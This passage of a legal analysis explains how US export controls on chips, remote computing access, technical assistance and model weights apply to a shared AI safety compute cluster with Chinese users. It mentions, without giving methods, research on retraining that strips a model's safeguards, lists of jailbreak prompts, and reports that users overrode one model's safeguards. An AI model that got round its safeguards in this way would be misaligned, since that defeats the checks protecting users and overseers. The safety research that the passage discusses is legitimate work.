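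The limit applies to computing speed, regardless of how long the chips are used. A laboratory that uses 500 H100s around the clock for a year stays below it, while one that uses 1,000 for a weekend exceeds it. Averaging over the month is unlikely to help, because a user who has 1,500 chips for two weeks and none for the next two has still had 1,500 chips. It is safer to assume that the user's peak computing speed counts.

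A harder problem is whether to count the computing power a customer uses or the power it can access. Suppose a university in Shanghai shares a cluster of 2,000 H100s with other customers through a single queue, and seldom uses more than 50 chips. Measured by use, the university receives about 800,000 TPP. But its account lets it submit jobs to any machine, so it arguably has access to all 2,000 chips, or nearly 32 million TPP. The rule refers to "access to a significant volume of computing power", so BIS could argue for the larger figure.

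The operator can settle the matter by having the scheduler confine all restricted-headquarters users to a fixed group of 700 H100s, which limits them to about 11 million TPP on either measure. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves restricted-headquarters customers from the rest, and the same approach works inside a single building. On a safety cluster, however, joint projects would have to run inside the smaller group. If an American partner used the other 1,300 chips for a project shared with Shanghai, that could count as computing power "for" the Shanghai team.

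Splitting a cluster between two cities doesn't avoid the licence requirement if the two sites operate as one. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", meaning sites that pool their machines over a network, distribute jobs across them and keep copies of the same data. The link can be purely digital. A cluster for Chinese users with 500 H100s in Zurich and 500 in Singapore, run from one queue, provides about 15.8 million TPP and needs a licence.

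Two facilities shouldn't count as linked merely because they share a customer, as when a Chinese laboratory rents 500 H100s in Zurich and 500 from an unrelated company in Norway. Arrangements in between, such as research networks, are less clear. These networks often let a scientist log in to several national computing centres with one password and copy data among them, while each centre schedules its own jobs. Such a network shares some resources but does not balance workloads, so an operator that wants to join one should ask BIS before assuming that each centre has its own limit.

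### How the licence reaches a change of use

BIS's November rule requires a licence to deliver the chip because of the customers who would use it remotely. It does not declare that remote access is an export. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items, and logging in to a distant machine fits none of these comfortably. Crowell & Moring explain that the bill passed by the House would add remote access to the list, but the November rule works without that addition.

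The rule treats a switch from a permitted use to providing access above the limit as an in-country transfer. Otherwise, an operator could buy chips for European users, wait a month and then open them to everyone. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule applies whether or not the person who holds the chip took part in the original sale.

Suppose a foundation in Zurich buys 2,000 H100s in 2025 for medical research in European hospitals, and its supplier needs no licence. In January 2027 a university in Beijing asks to use 900 of the chips, which total about 14 million TPP. Opening accounts for the university would be an in-country transfer for a prohibited use, so the foundation would first need a licence from BIS, even if it has no American staff and has never dealt with a US agency.

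An operator that adds one Chinese research group every few months will eventually exceed the limit by approving an account that looks no different from the earlier ones, so it has to check the total before each approval. Corporate takeovers are a further risk. If a company in Shenzhen buys a Dutch start-up that rents 800 H100s, the start-up becomes a restricted-headquarters user even though the operator has done nothing. It is unclear how the rule applies at that moment, because the operator has not transferred anything, but continuing the service after learning of the takeover would be risky. Rental contracts could require customers to report changes of ownership in advance and let the operator suspend access.

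BIS has little practical power over a foundation in Zurich except through its control over chip exports, but that control gives it considerable leverage. Its rule mentions Entity List designations and temporary export prohibitions for foreign persons involved in evasion. An operator that lost access to American hardware could not expand and eventually could not replace failed parts.

### Data centres that already had Chinese customers

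Data centres that were already above the limit when the rule came out must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027, to continue the service. Applying by then is not enough. The EAR give the government up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, so an operator that took a few weeks to study the rule may run out of time through no fault of its own. Morrison Foerster reports a separate 30-day allowance for certain shipments that were already on their way.

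Under the rule, a data centre that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". BIS does not call the continued service a violation, probably because a data centre that carries on as before makes no export, reexport or transfer that could require a licence. BIS can still refuse to let it have more chips.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese-headquartered companies remote access. That status matters because, if the original delivery of a chip broke the law, later owners and users can be liable under General Prohibition Ten, which bans dealing in an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred.

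Legal exposure probably depends largely on the word "for". Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence for chips that are "for" an entity headquartered in a restricted country, wherever the chips go. BIS used the same word in its May 2026 guidance. If a Malaysian company bought 10,000 chips after signing a contract to rent all of them to one Chinese customer, an official could say that the chips were for that customer from the beginning, even though the Malaysian company owned them.

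The opposing case is at least as good. In an earlier version of the control, BIS illustrated "for an entity" with a cloud provider headquartered in China but located abroad. That company receives the chips and does not merely rent time on them. Providers could also rely on the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014, which treated computing power as a service. And if the older control already covered remote customers, BIS would hardly have needed a new section with a new limit. BIS calls § 744.24 a "logical extension" of the existing controls, which suggests that it adds something to them.

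The May 2026 guidance does not resolve the question. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that its assurance to "bona fide" data centre operators does not define the term or give a timeline. A new safety cluster buying used servers from a data centre with a large Chinese tenant should ask when they were delivered, for whom, and under what licence, since a low price may reflect a licensing problem. A cluster that plans to rent space inside an existing data centre should ask the landlord the same questions.

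### Which users count

If an operator rents 300 H100s to each of three Chinese universities, each university receives about 4.7 million TPP and together they receive about 14 million. Whether the operator needs a licence depends on whether the limit applies to each user separately or to all of them combined. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to access for "an entity", and Wiley Rein describes power provided "to an entity", which could mean that each university has its own allowance. But the summary at the top of the rule and Morrison Foerster's account of the limit both refer to "companies", which could mean that the limit is combined.

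The limit seems more likely to be read as a single total than as a separate allowance for each customer. BIS wants to control how much computing power a data centre supplies to China, and it counts linked data centres together so that operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the supply. It would be odd to let them avoid it by splitting the customers instead. Officials might also treat the Chinese education ministry as the universities' common parent, although the rule refers to a parent "company". An operator that relied on separate allowances would be taking a large risk on one ambiguous word, which BIS could clarify by publishing an answer.

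**Universities and non-profits.** It is not safe to assume that the control covers only "companies", which would let Tsinghua University use the cluster without limit while Alibaba could not. The more detailed description of the control uses "entity", and BIS plainly regards a university as an entity, since it has had Chinese universities on its Entity List for years. The dangers that BIS cites, such as weapons development and cyber-espionage, also do not depend on whether the user makes a profit. State laboratories should expect the same treatment as universities.

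**User nationality.** The rule depends on where a user's institution is headquartered, not on the user's nationality. Computing power used by a Chinese doctoral student at a university in Zurich therefore does not count, while computing power used by an American professor employed by a university in Beijing does.

Many researchers have more than one affiliation, however. A visiting scholar in Zurich may still be paid by a laboratory in Shanghai and be running experiments for it. The operator could reasonably ask every applicant which institution the work is for, who pays for it and who will receive the results. Because everyone gets the same questions, the operator need not single people out by nationality.

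The rule covers any user whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in a restricted country. It therefore covers Duke Kunshan University and NYU Shanghai, which have American partner universities but are Chinese legal entities with campuses in China. The Beijing office of an American company is less clear, since it may be a branch or a Chinese company with its own headquarters. An independent researcher in Shanghai has no headquarters in the ordinary sense, but a cautious operator would treat that person as covered too.

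### Access to a hosted model

Many safety experiments do not need control of the chips. The operator could run a model on its own machines and let outside teams send it prompts through an API and receive only the model's answers. In one sense the operator would be selling text, not computing power, but every answer takes computing power to produce, and the words "indirect" and "for" could cover this arrangement.

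According to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US regulations, BIS's terms for pre-approved data centres did not prohibit API access to models or renting out machines to run them as of August 2026. The operator should not assume that § 744.24 is as permissive. BIS justified the new control by the danger that rivals could train or run advanced models, so it is concerned about both. The exemption for recommender systems also suggests that running models counts, since these systems mostly run models that are already trained and would not need an exemption otherwise.

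A safety cluster usually provides too little computing power this way for the legal question to matter in practice. If one copy of a model runs on 16 H100s, then even if every chip counts, the Chinese teams that query it have access to about 250,000 TPP. The operator could serve dozens of such copies before approaching the limit. The limit would become a problem only if the operator offered a popular model to thousands of users across a large part of the cluster. Hosted access therefore looks like the easiest form of cooperation under this rule, at least for evaluations. It would be less useful to interpretability researchers, who need to see inside the model, but the operator could let them submit experiments that run alongside the model and return only measurements.

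### Whether safety research gets special treatment

The only exemption BIS announced for a kind of work is for commercial recommender systems. An operator above the limit therefore needs a licence even if all its users study AI safety. The EAR's exclusion for fundamental research does not remove this requirement, because it covers research results, not the chips used to produce them.

BIS has reason to hesitate over a general exemption. When safety researchers retrain a model for harmful purposes to measure the danger, the record of chips and jobs looks the same as if a military laboratory had retrained it for actual use. To tell the two apart, officials would have to rely on who the researchers were and what happened to the results.

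Case-by-case review gives the operator a chance to make its argument. It could describe the projects, name the institutions, limit the number of chips and promise that trained weights will not leave the site without permission. It could also offer to let outsiders inspect the logs, which an ordinary cloud company would be reluctant to do with its customers' logs. The rule is only a few weeks old, so it is unknown whether BIS would give much weight to a safety purpose. An operator could apply for a small, well-documented project first, since it would learn more about BIS's attitude from the answer than from the text of the rule.

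## Engineers, know-how and technical assistance

Staff can break US export law even if their cluster stays below the limit of 12,000,000 TPP. American engineers remain bound by US law in any country, and a conversation or a shared document can count as an export even if no hardware is shipped. Ordinary safety research seldom needs a licence for either reason. The difficult cases involve users with links to military intelligence, and findings that researchers want to keep secret because they are dangerous.

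### What US persons may not support

Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts what US persons do, wherever they do it. It would apply to an American engineer even on a cluster built entirely from parts outside US jurisdiction. Anyone physically in the United States is also a US person, so a Swiss engineer counts as one while answering a user's questions at a conference in San Francisco.

The eCFR is the US government's continuously updated online text of its regulations. According to the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, as of August 2026 US persons needed a licence to support:

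- nuclear explosive devices, except in a list of exempt countries
- missiles, in Cuba and in countries that raise missile technology concerns
- chemical or biological weapons, anywhere in the world
- whole plants for making chemical weapons precursors, outside the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their controls on such materials
- military-intelligence end uses or end users in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and countries under the strictest US embargoes, such as Iran and North Korea

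All five apply to China. "Support" includes moving items that are not themselves subject to the EAR, or helping someone else move them. It also includes performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" one of these uses or users. This last part matters most for a cluster because it covers an engineer's ordinary job.

The more reasonable reading of the knowledge test is that the engineer must know something about the particular user or project. Taken literally, "may assist or benefit" could cover almost any technical work with a Chinese institution, since a military intelligence service might one day find a use for it. An American official could also argue that any Chinese partner is a risk because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations there to assist intelligence work. But if that general duty were enough to establish knowledge,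 Americans would need a licence for every service to every Chinese organisation, and the knowledge test would have no purpose.

The military-intelligence category is also narrower than it sounds. § 744.22 of the EAR defines a military-intelligence end user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed services or national guard. A civilian university does not meet this definition even if it does defence research, but a laboratory it runs for such an organisation might.

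BIS added this category in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). In *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), it proposed also covering help for ordinary military users, military production and intelligence services outside the armed forces. BIS had not written the proposal into § 744.6 by August 2026. If it does, American staff could need a licence they don't need now to help some Chinese universities that hold defence contracts.

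An operator cannot count on getting a licence for any of this work. BIS reviews applications to support military intelligence under a presumption of denial, and it denies applications to support weapons programmes if the help would make a material contribution. No licence exception applies to the weapons categories. BIS can also tell a particular person or organisation that a planned activity needs a licence. It can do this by telephone if it confirms in writing within two working days.

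The best-known part of § 744.6 dates from October 2022, when BIS restricted Americans from supplying or servicing certain equipment at Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and many American engineers stopped work there. That part exempts Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries. The exemption does not cover the weapons and military-intelligence prohibitions, so an American who works for a Swiss foundation must comply with them in full. US government employees are exempt from the military-intelligence prohibition when carrying out authorised official duties, which may give a government evaluator more freedom than a university colleague.

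### The May 2025 statement on AI training

On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS applied these general prohibitions to AI. Its policy statement, BIS (2025), warns that access to advanced chips for training models could help D:5 countries or Macau with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It identifies three activities that may need a licence:

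1. supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for a party headquartered in one of those places
2. putting chips that a cloud provider already holds to that use, which counts as an in-country transfer
3. providing support or services, as a US person, that will or may assist such training

The sentence that introduces all three items limits them to cases where there is knowledge that the model will serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose, although each item, read alone, seems to cover any training for a Chinese customer. So an American who helps a Beijing university train a model for detecting deception in other models does not need a licence simply because the university is in Beijing.

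Law firms nevertheless advised caution. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* treats training for a customer in a D:5 country as a red flag, a warning sign that calls for further checks. If the supplier or engineer ignores it, BIS might have enough to bring a case. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) adds that although BIS did not issue the statement as a regulation, publishing it gives exporters "knowledge" that can lead to a licence requirement, so an operator can no longer plausibly claim to have been unaware of the risk.

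BIS issued separate guidance on the same day that lists warning signs and the checks it expects even when there are none. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that companies should run these checks on new customers and on cloud providers, especially outside Country Group A:1. That group is mostly members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms and dual-use exports. Switzerland is in the group but Singapore is not, so a Singaporean operator should expect more questions.

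The supplier should ask the data centre to confirm that the end user is allowed to operate there and that the building can run the servers. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*, BIS also expects additional review of data centres of 10 megawatts or more. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a cluster at the 12,000,000 TPP limit needs only about one megawatt before cooling. A safety cluster would usually fall well below the 10-megawatt threshold, unless it is housed in a large commercial data centre.

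The EAR's general red flags also apply to rented computing power. They include a customer who is reluctant to explain the end use and a product whose capabilities do not fit the customer's line of business. On a safety cluster, examples would be a linguistics group that asks to retrain a model on satellite images or an applicant who will not name the project's funder.

BIS does not appear to have withdrawn the statement. The prohibitions behind it predate the AI Diffusion Rule, so they did not lapse when that rule did. Unlike the remote access rule of November 2026, the statement sets no minimum amount of computing power, so training on 50 chips could need a licence if the operator knew that the model was for a military intelligence service. BIS amended the same part of the EAR in November, so an operator should check the current wording of § 744.6 before relying on the August text.

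Non-American operators are exposed too. BIS warned that it may add foreign parties to the Entity List for training models that could support these uses, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". A Swiss operator could therefore lose its supply of American chips over a project that complied with the EAR. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded* concludes that BIS will scrutinise transactions in advanced chips wherever they occur, whether or not an American takes part.

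### When an explanation counts as an export

The EAR also control technology, which means information needed to develop, produce, use, install, maintain or repair an item. A person releases technology by sharing it with a foreigner in speech or writing, or by letting a foreigner inspect something in a way that reveals it. The same applies to source code, the form of a program that people write and read.

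Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States is a deemed export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. Releasing it in one foreign country to a citizen of another is a deemed reexport. If a Swiss engineer in Zurich shows a controlled American document to a Chinese colleague, the EAR treat the document as having gone to China. The operator may therefore need a licence to show certain documents to a Chinese doctoral student at a Zurich university. Nationality does not matter when the operator adds up computing power.

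Whether sharing technology requires a licence depends on the technology's ECCN. Technology that is subject to the EAR but has no entry on the control list is classified as EAR99. It can go to most recipients, including many Chinese universities, without a licence unless the recipient is on the Entity List or the sender knows of a prohibited use. BIS appears to have no entry for methods of training, testing or interpreting AI models as such, so most technical conversations on a cluster would at worst be EAR99. Sharing a model's weights raises separate questions.

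Helping a user debug a crashed job is usually safe, because the engineer will mostly draw on public manuals, and advice about the user's own program reveals little about how to build or repair a chip. Confidential documents from a chip manufacturer need more care. For most entries on the control list, technology for the "use" of an item means information that covers all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. A tip about operating a server doesn't meet that definition, but a complete internal service manual might.

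BIS left deemed exports and deemed reexports out of the new licence requirement for chip technology when it introduced the chip controls in 2022. If the November 2026 rule has kept this exclusion, a Chinese engineer employed in Zurich could read the service manual without a licence. Emailing the manual to Shanghai would be an actual reexport, which the exclusion does not cover. The end-use control on remote access also covers technology associated with the chips, as Morrison Foerster notes, so an operator above the limit needs to consider documents as well as hardware.

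Support staff can also undermine the argument that remote access is only a service, for example by sending a user a copy of a licensed program. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS's older position on hosted software also did not cover users who received a licence key. An administrator can even need an export licence to send a password, if they know it will give access to controlled files to someone who needs a licence to see them.

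European, British and Singaporean law also control some technical assistance, under tests of their own.

### Published work and fundamental research

The EAR do not cover published information, which includes anything the public can obtain and pass on without restriction, such as a journal article, an open conference talk or a freely accessible web page. A manuscript counts as published when its authors send it to co-authors, editors or reviewers intending to make it public if it is accepted. A Chinese and an American researcher can therefore exchange drafts of a joint paper on interpretability without a licence.

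The exclusion for fundamental research covers technology and software that arise during research, or result from it, if the researchers intend to publish them. The research must be of a kind whose results scientists ordinarily share widely, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions on publication for proprietary or national security reasons. Laboratory notes, failed experiments and whiteboard conversations can qualify, but confidential information that a company supplies for the research does not.

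Neither exclusion permits an American to assist a prohibited user. In § 744.6, BIS applies both exclusions to the restrictions on chip factories but not to those on weapons and military intelligence. An American who publishes a training method online still needs a licence to help a Chinese military intelligence unit apply it, because that help is a service to the unit.

For users without such links, the harder problem is secrecy. Much evaluation work is useful only if the tests stay private, because a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to answer them. Researchers also withhold some results that would help criminals. The fundamental research exclusion does not cover these tests and results because the researchers do not intend to publish them. The EAR allow a sponsor to check a manuscript for its own proprietary information, but a review board with the power to stop publication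 of dangerous results is harder to reconcile with the exclusion. A cluster that handles hazardous findings responsibly could therefore have less legal protection than one that publishes everything.

Losing the exclusion does not always mean needing a licence. A list of prompts that make a model ignore its safeguards is probably EAR99, if it is subject to the EAR at all. A red-team finding in cybersecurity could be more sensitive, since BIS controls technology for developing "intrusion software", meaning software that evades a computer's protections to extract data or run outside instructions. BIS exempts vulnerability disclosure from that control, so reporting a flaw to the people who can fix it is safer than giving a Chinese partner a working attack.

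General security recommendations on how a laboratory should protect its model weights can go into a public guide. Advice on one laboratory's network is a private service, and the adviser has to consider who runs the laboratory and whether the advice includes controlled encryption technology. It would be unfortunate if lawyers discouraged all such advice, because stolen weights are a danger to both sides.

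Work on technical standards offers another route. In July 2024 BIS (2024) changed its rules so that export controls would not hinder American companies' legitimate standards work. The change lets participants share certain technology and software, even with organisations on the Entity List, to develop a standard. A joint team that wants a common testing protocol might therefore be better off drafting it in a recognised standards body. This would suit secret test questions poorly, because standards bodies normally publish what they agree.

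Bills in Congress would go further than these rules and bar some joint AI research altogether.

### An American engineer tunes a training run

Suppose an engineer who is a US citizen works for a Swiss foundation that runs a cluster in Zurich. A university in Beijing is using 200 of the cluster's H100s to test how easily retraining removes an openly released model's safeguards. The run keeps failing, and the university asks the engineer to adjust the settings and stay on call until it finishes.

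The computing power is about 3.2 million TPP, well below the limit. The engineer's work is still a service by a US person, and retraining counts as training, so the May 2025 statement is relevant. The engineer needs a licence only if they have knowledge that the work may assist a listed use or user. Nothing about an ordinary university project on safeguards suggests this, but the operator should ask who funds it, which laboratory will receive the model and what data the team uses. It should keep the answers, which would be its best evidence if BIS later asked what it knew.

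If the funder is an intelligence organisation of the Chinese armed forces, the engineer has to stop, because BIS would almost certainly refuse a licence. Handing the work to a Swiss colleague would remove the engineer's legal exposure, but not that of an American supervisor who knowingly kept managing the project. The operator could also still be added to the Entity List. If the money comes from another branch of the Chinese military, § 744.6 probably does not apply, though it could if BIS adopts its 2024 proposal. Other controls on supplying military users might still apply to the chips, and a cautious operator would decline the project.

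The technical advice itself is the easy part of the legal analysis. Choosing a learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, involves no controlled chip technology, and most of the engineer's other advice can come from public documentation.

### A joint team shares a test for dangerous biological knowledge

Suppose an American biologist and a Chinese colleague write 300 questions to test whether a model could help someone produce a dangerous pathogen. They agree never to publish the questions or answers. The agreement is sensible, but it probably means the fundamental research exclusion does not cover the test.

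They then need to check what the test contains. Facts from textbooks and journals are still published information even when collected in a private file. Unpublished answers that explain how to overcome a particular problem in growing a listed pathogen could be controlled technology, which needs a licence for China. If the American shares such answers with the Chinese biologist in Zurich, that is a deemed reexport, and BIS's exclusion for chip technology does not cover biology. As a US person, the American would also need a licence to give help that they know might assist a biological weapons programme, although nothing in an ordinary academic collaboration suggests one.

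Where the team stores the file also matters. Anything in the United States is subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies, including questions that the Chinese biologist wrote alone in Beijing. If the team keeps the file on a server in Boston, sending it back to the biologist is an export. Keeping it in Zurich avoids this, but American technology in the file stays subject to the EAR there.

The team can reduce the problem by writing about less dangerous organisms or about general laboratory skills that stand in for the sensitive ones. The WMDP benchmark, published in 2024, uses such questions, and its makers removed sensitive material before releasing it. For the rest, each side could write its own questions and give them to the operator, which would run the test and return only scores. These would show the other side how much a model knows without revealing the knowledge. The operator's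 staff would still see the questions, so the operator would have to consider nationality when choosing who handles them, and check whether local employment law allows that.

### A Chinese visitor sees the cluster's security design

A security engineer from a Shanghai laboratory comes to Zurich to decide whether the laboratory can trust the cluster with its models. The engineer walks through the server room, studies the network diagrams and asks to read the code that keeps users apart.

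Letting a visitor walk past the racks releases little or nothing, because an inspection counts as a release only if it reveals technology or source code. Showing the visitor diagrams or software could release much more. If the operator's Swiss staff designed the system themselves, without controlled American technology, the design may not be subject to the EAR. If it incorporates a US manufacturer's confidential documents or unpublished encryption code, the operator has to classify that material before showing it, and the manufacturer's contract may forbid disclosure. The visitor's employer also matters, since showing material to an Entity List company could require a licence even if another laboratory can see it freely.

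The operator could avoid much of this by publishing the design and the source code before the visit. Once public, both are generally outside the EAR, though publicly available encryption source code can require a notice to the US government first. Publication would also let each side's own experts look for weaknesses, which suits the purpose of the cluster. Passwords, cryptographic keys and guard patrol details would stay private, and the visitor does not need them to judge the design.

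## Model weights brought to the cluster or made there

Unlike chips, which stay where the operator installs them, weights are files that anyone with access can copy. A one-terabyte model fits on a single drive, and a 10-gigabit connection can transfer it off-site in under 15 minutes. Laboratories bring models to a safety cluster for testing, and researchers train new ones there.

The EAR have had no entry specifically for model weights since November 2026. They had one for the previous 22 months, but BIS never enforced it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also restricted two American models by sending their developer a letter.

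### The control that BIS never enforced

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created ECCN 4E091 in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the formal text of the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry covered models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations whose developers have not published the weights. BIS used training computation as a rough measure of capability and said it would consider better measures. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, the 757 H100s that Chinese users can share without a licence would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The entry would therefore have mattered to a safety cluster mainly when a laboratory brought in a model it had trained elsewhere.

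BIS wanted to examine every transfer because a single theft could be permanent. A thief can make unlimited copies of the weights, and can remove a model's safeguards more easily than someone who only sends it prompts. The entry therefore required a licence for every country, with an exception and a presumption of approval for 18 allies and partners. Switzerland and Singapore were not among them. If a Swiss foundation had applied to receive the weights of a leading American model, BIS would have presumed denial, but an American laboratory could have stored the weights in its own facility in Zurich if it met BIS's security conditions.

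The entry left out three kinds of model:

- models with published weights
- published models that someone had fine-tuned, meaning trained further, with no more than 2 × 10²⁵ extra operations or 25 per cent of the computation needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher
- closed models less capable than the best published one

BIS reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal a model weaker than one they could download. It also judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being, partly because small research groups use them to study safety.

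A special version of the foreign direct product rule also covered weights trained abroad. If a Swiss team had trained a large enough closed model on H100s in Zurich, the weights would have been subject to the EAR because the H100s were, and further training on other chips would not have changed that.

BIS dropped enforcement two days before companies had to comply, but the text stayed in the regulations, and according to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge the risk themselves. On 19 November 2026 BIS removed 4E091 along with most of the rule. BIS said the rule had "never been enforced", so operators have no penalty cases to learn from.

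### What still applies to weights

Closed American weights are still subject to the EAR even though the entry was removed. Most are probably now EAR99, the category for unlisted items. A model built for a controlled purpose, such as designing missile parts, could fall under an existing entry for that technology.

It is not entirely settled that weights count as "technology" under the EAR, but BIS put 4E091 among its technology entries, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone access to weights probably releases technology. An operator would be safer assuming it does.

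The usual limits on EAR99 items still apply, so the sender has to check that the recipient is not on the Entity List and that the weights will not be used for weapons or military intelligence. Sending weights to Cuba, Iran or North Korea also generally needs permission. Within those limits, a laboratory can usually send closed weights to a civilian university in Beijing without a US licence.

Weights that a Swiss or Chinese team trains in Zurich should no longer be subject to the EAR just because the team used American chips. The foreign direct product rule for weights applied only to models in 4E091.

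Published weights fall outside the EAR under the exclusion for published information. Weights may not qualify if the developer sends them only to approved applicants or forbids recipients to share them, even if it calls the model open.

Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, so any restriction has to apply somewhere else. A US attempt to license publication would probably be challenged in court. Vagle (2026) finds in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution, but recommends building speech protections into any licensing system anyway.

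### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards for public use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to model* (2026), officials cited reports that users could override those safeguards and use the model to create cybersecurity threats.

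The order was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that particular transactions need a licence. It covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June a second letter exempted a list of approved organisations from the requirement for Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Tech Policy Press) quotes the passage extending this exemption to their foreign employees. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

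The order's legal basis was weak in places. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on the EAR's military-intelligence provisions. Those provisions name countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Because Commerce lifted the order a week later, the court may never rule on that claim.

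Commerce does not appear to have announced another such order since, but it could do so at any time. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS might instead publish a general control based on technical thresholds, using its holding category for new technologies. A lab that wants to place its newest model on a safety cluster would be wise to ask BIS first, even if the weights appear to be EAR99.

### A laboratory uploads closed weights for testing

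An American laboratory that sends closed weights from California to Zurich is exporting them. If the weights are EAR99, the laboratory needs no licence for Switzerland or Singapore, but it has to consider everyone who could copy them, including the operator's staff and other users. If a company on the Entity List could open the files, the laboratory would risk making an unlicensed transfer.

Under section 734.18 of the EAR, sending or storing a file is not an export if the file stays encrypted to a set standard from the sender to the intended recipient and nobody deliberately stores it in Russia or a D:5 country. The cluster has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so this exclusion covers only transport and storage. Some chips can decrypt data inside protected memory that the machine's administrator cannot read. If only the laboratory held the key, the operator could argue that it never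 received the weights, but BIS does not appear to have ruled on such an arrangement.

When a lab in Shanghai uploads a closed model it trained itself, the EAR usually do not apply to the upload, although Chinese limits on exporting algorithms may. The EAR do apply if an American tester copies the file to a server in the United States.

Since US law would allow most of these transfers, the laboratory has to protect its model by contract. The agreement should state who may hold copies and keys, forbid moving the weights to other machines, require deletion after the test and let the laboratory inspect the logs. The laboratory also needs the right to withdraw the model immediately, because Commerce gave Anthropic only 90 minutes to act in June. The parties could use the security standard in the licence exception for 4E091. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced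 Computing Chips* (2025) lists its main parts as baseline security for chips and data, AI-specific cybersecurity, and personnel security.

### A rival's researchers query the model without copying it

A researcher in Shanghai who sends prompts to a model in Zurich and reads the answers never receives the weights. BIS has long held that remote access is a service, and on that view the laboratory has exported nothing. The computing power used to produce the answers may still count towards the 12,000,000 TPP limit.

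The June letter, however, treated giving a foreigner access to a model as releasing it. Harvard Law Review's essay finds this a considerable stretch. BIS has said that a release must reveal the underlying technology and that the mere possibility of access is not enough. The EAR also exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

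Mayer Brown adds that the bill to give BIS power over remote access suggests BIS does not yet have it. These arguments seem strong, but Anthropic's models were unavailable to most users for 18 days and no court had ruled by then, so a laboratory cannot plan on winning.

Under a separate theory, which the essay attributes to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, a model's individual answer could be controlled technology. If a model explained an unpublished step in making a controlled chip, the answer might need a licence. The operator can reduce this risk by keeping such subjects out of the tests or returning only scores.

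The limits of query-only access are less clear when researchers want more than text. An interpretability team may ask for activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates while producing an answer. Activations are not weights, but they reveal more about the model than its answers do. Summary measurements are safer to hand over than raw activations.

In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's replies to a very large number of questions. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. The practice is common and not in itself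 illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using it to build competing models.

The accusation makes American laboratories wary of joint testing, though it does not create a licence requirement. A thorough evaluation can look like distillation, since both involve sending thousands of prompts and saving the replies. The companies are also likely partners for safety work, and Alibaba's staff contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. A laboratory that let one of the six query an unreleased model would have to justify the decision to officials, who could respond with another letter.

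The operator could make access easier to defend by running the tests itself, keeping the replies and giving the outside team only the scores. If the team needs to read the replies, the contract can limit how many it sees, ban training on them and require their deletion. The laboratory should be able to see the logs and cut off an account. An ordinary customer account would not replace such an agreement. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic barred companies more than 50 per cent owned by firms from China and other places it does not serve, wherever those companies operate.

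### A joint team fine-tunes an open model

Suppose researchers from Boston and Beijing download a published model to the cluster and fine-tune it to see which safeguards survive. Because the original weights are published, neither side needs a licence to use or share them. The fine-tuned weights are a separate item and are not published until the team releases them.

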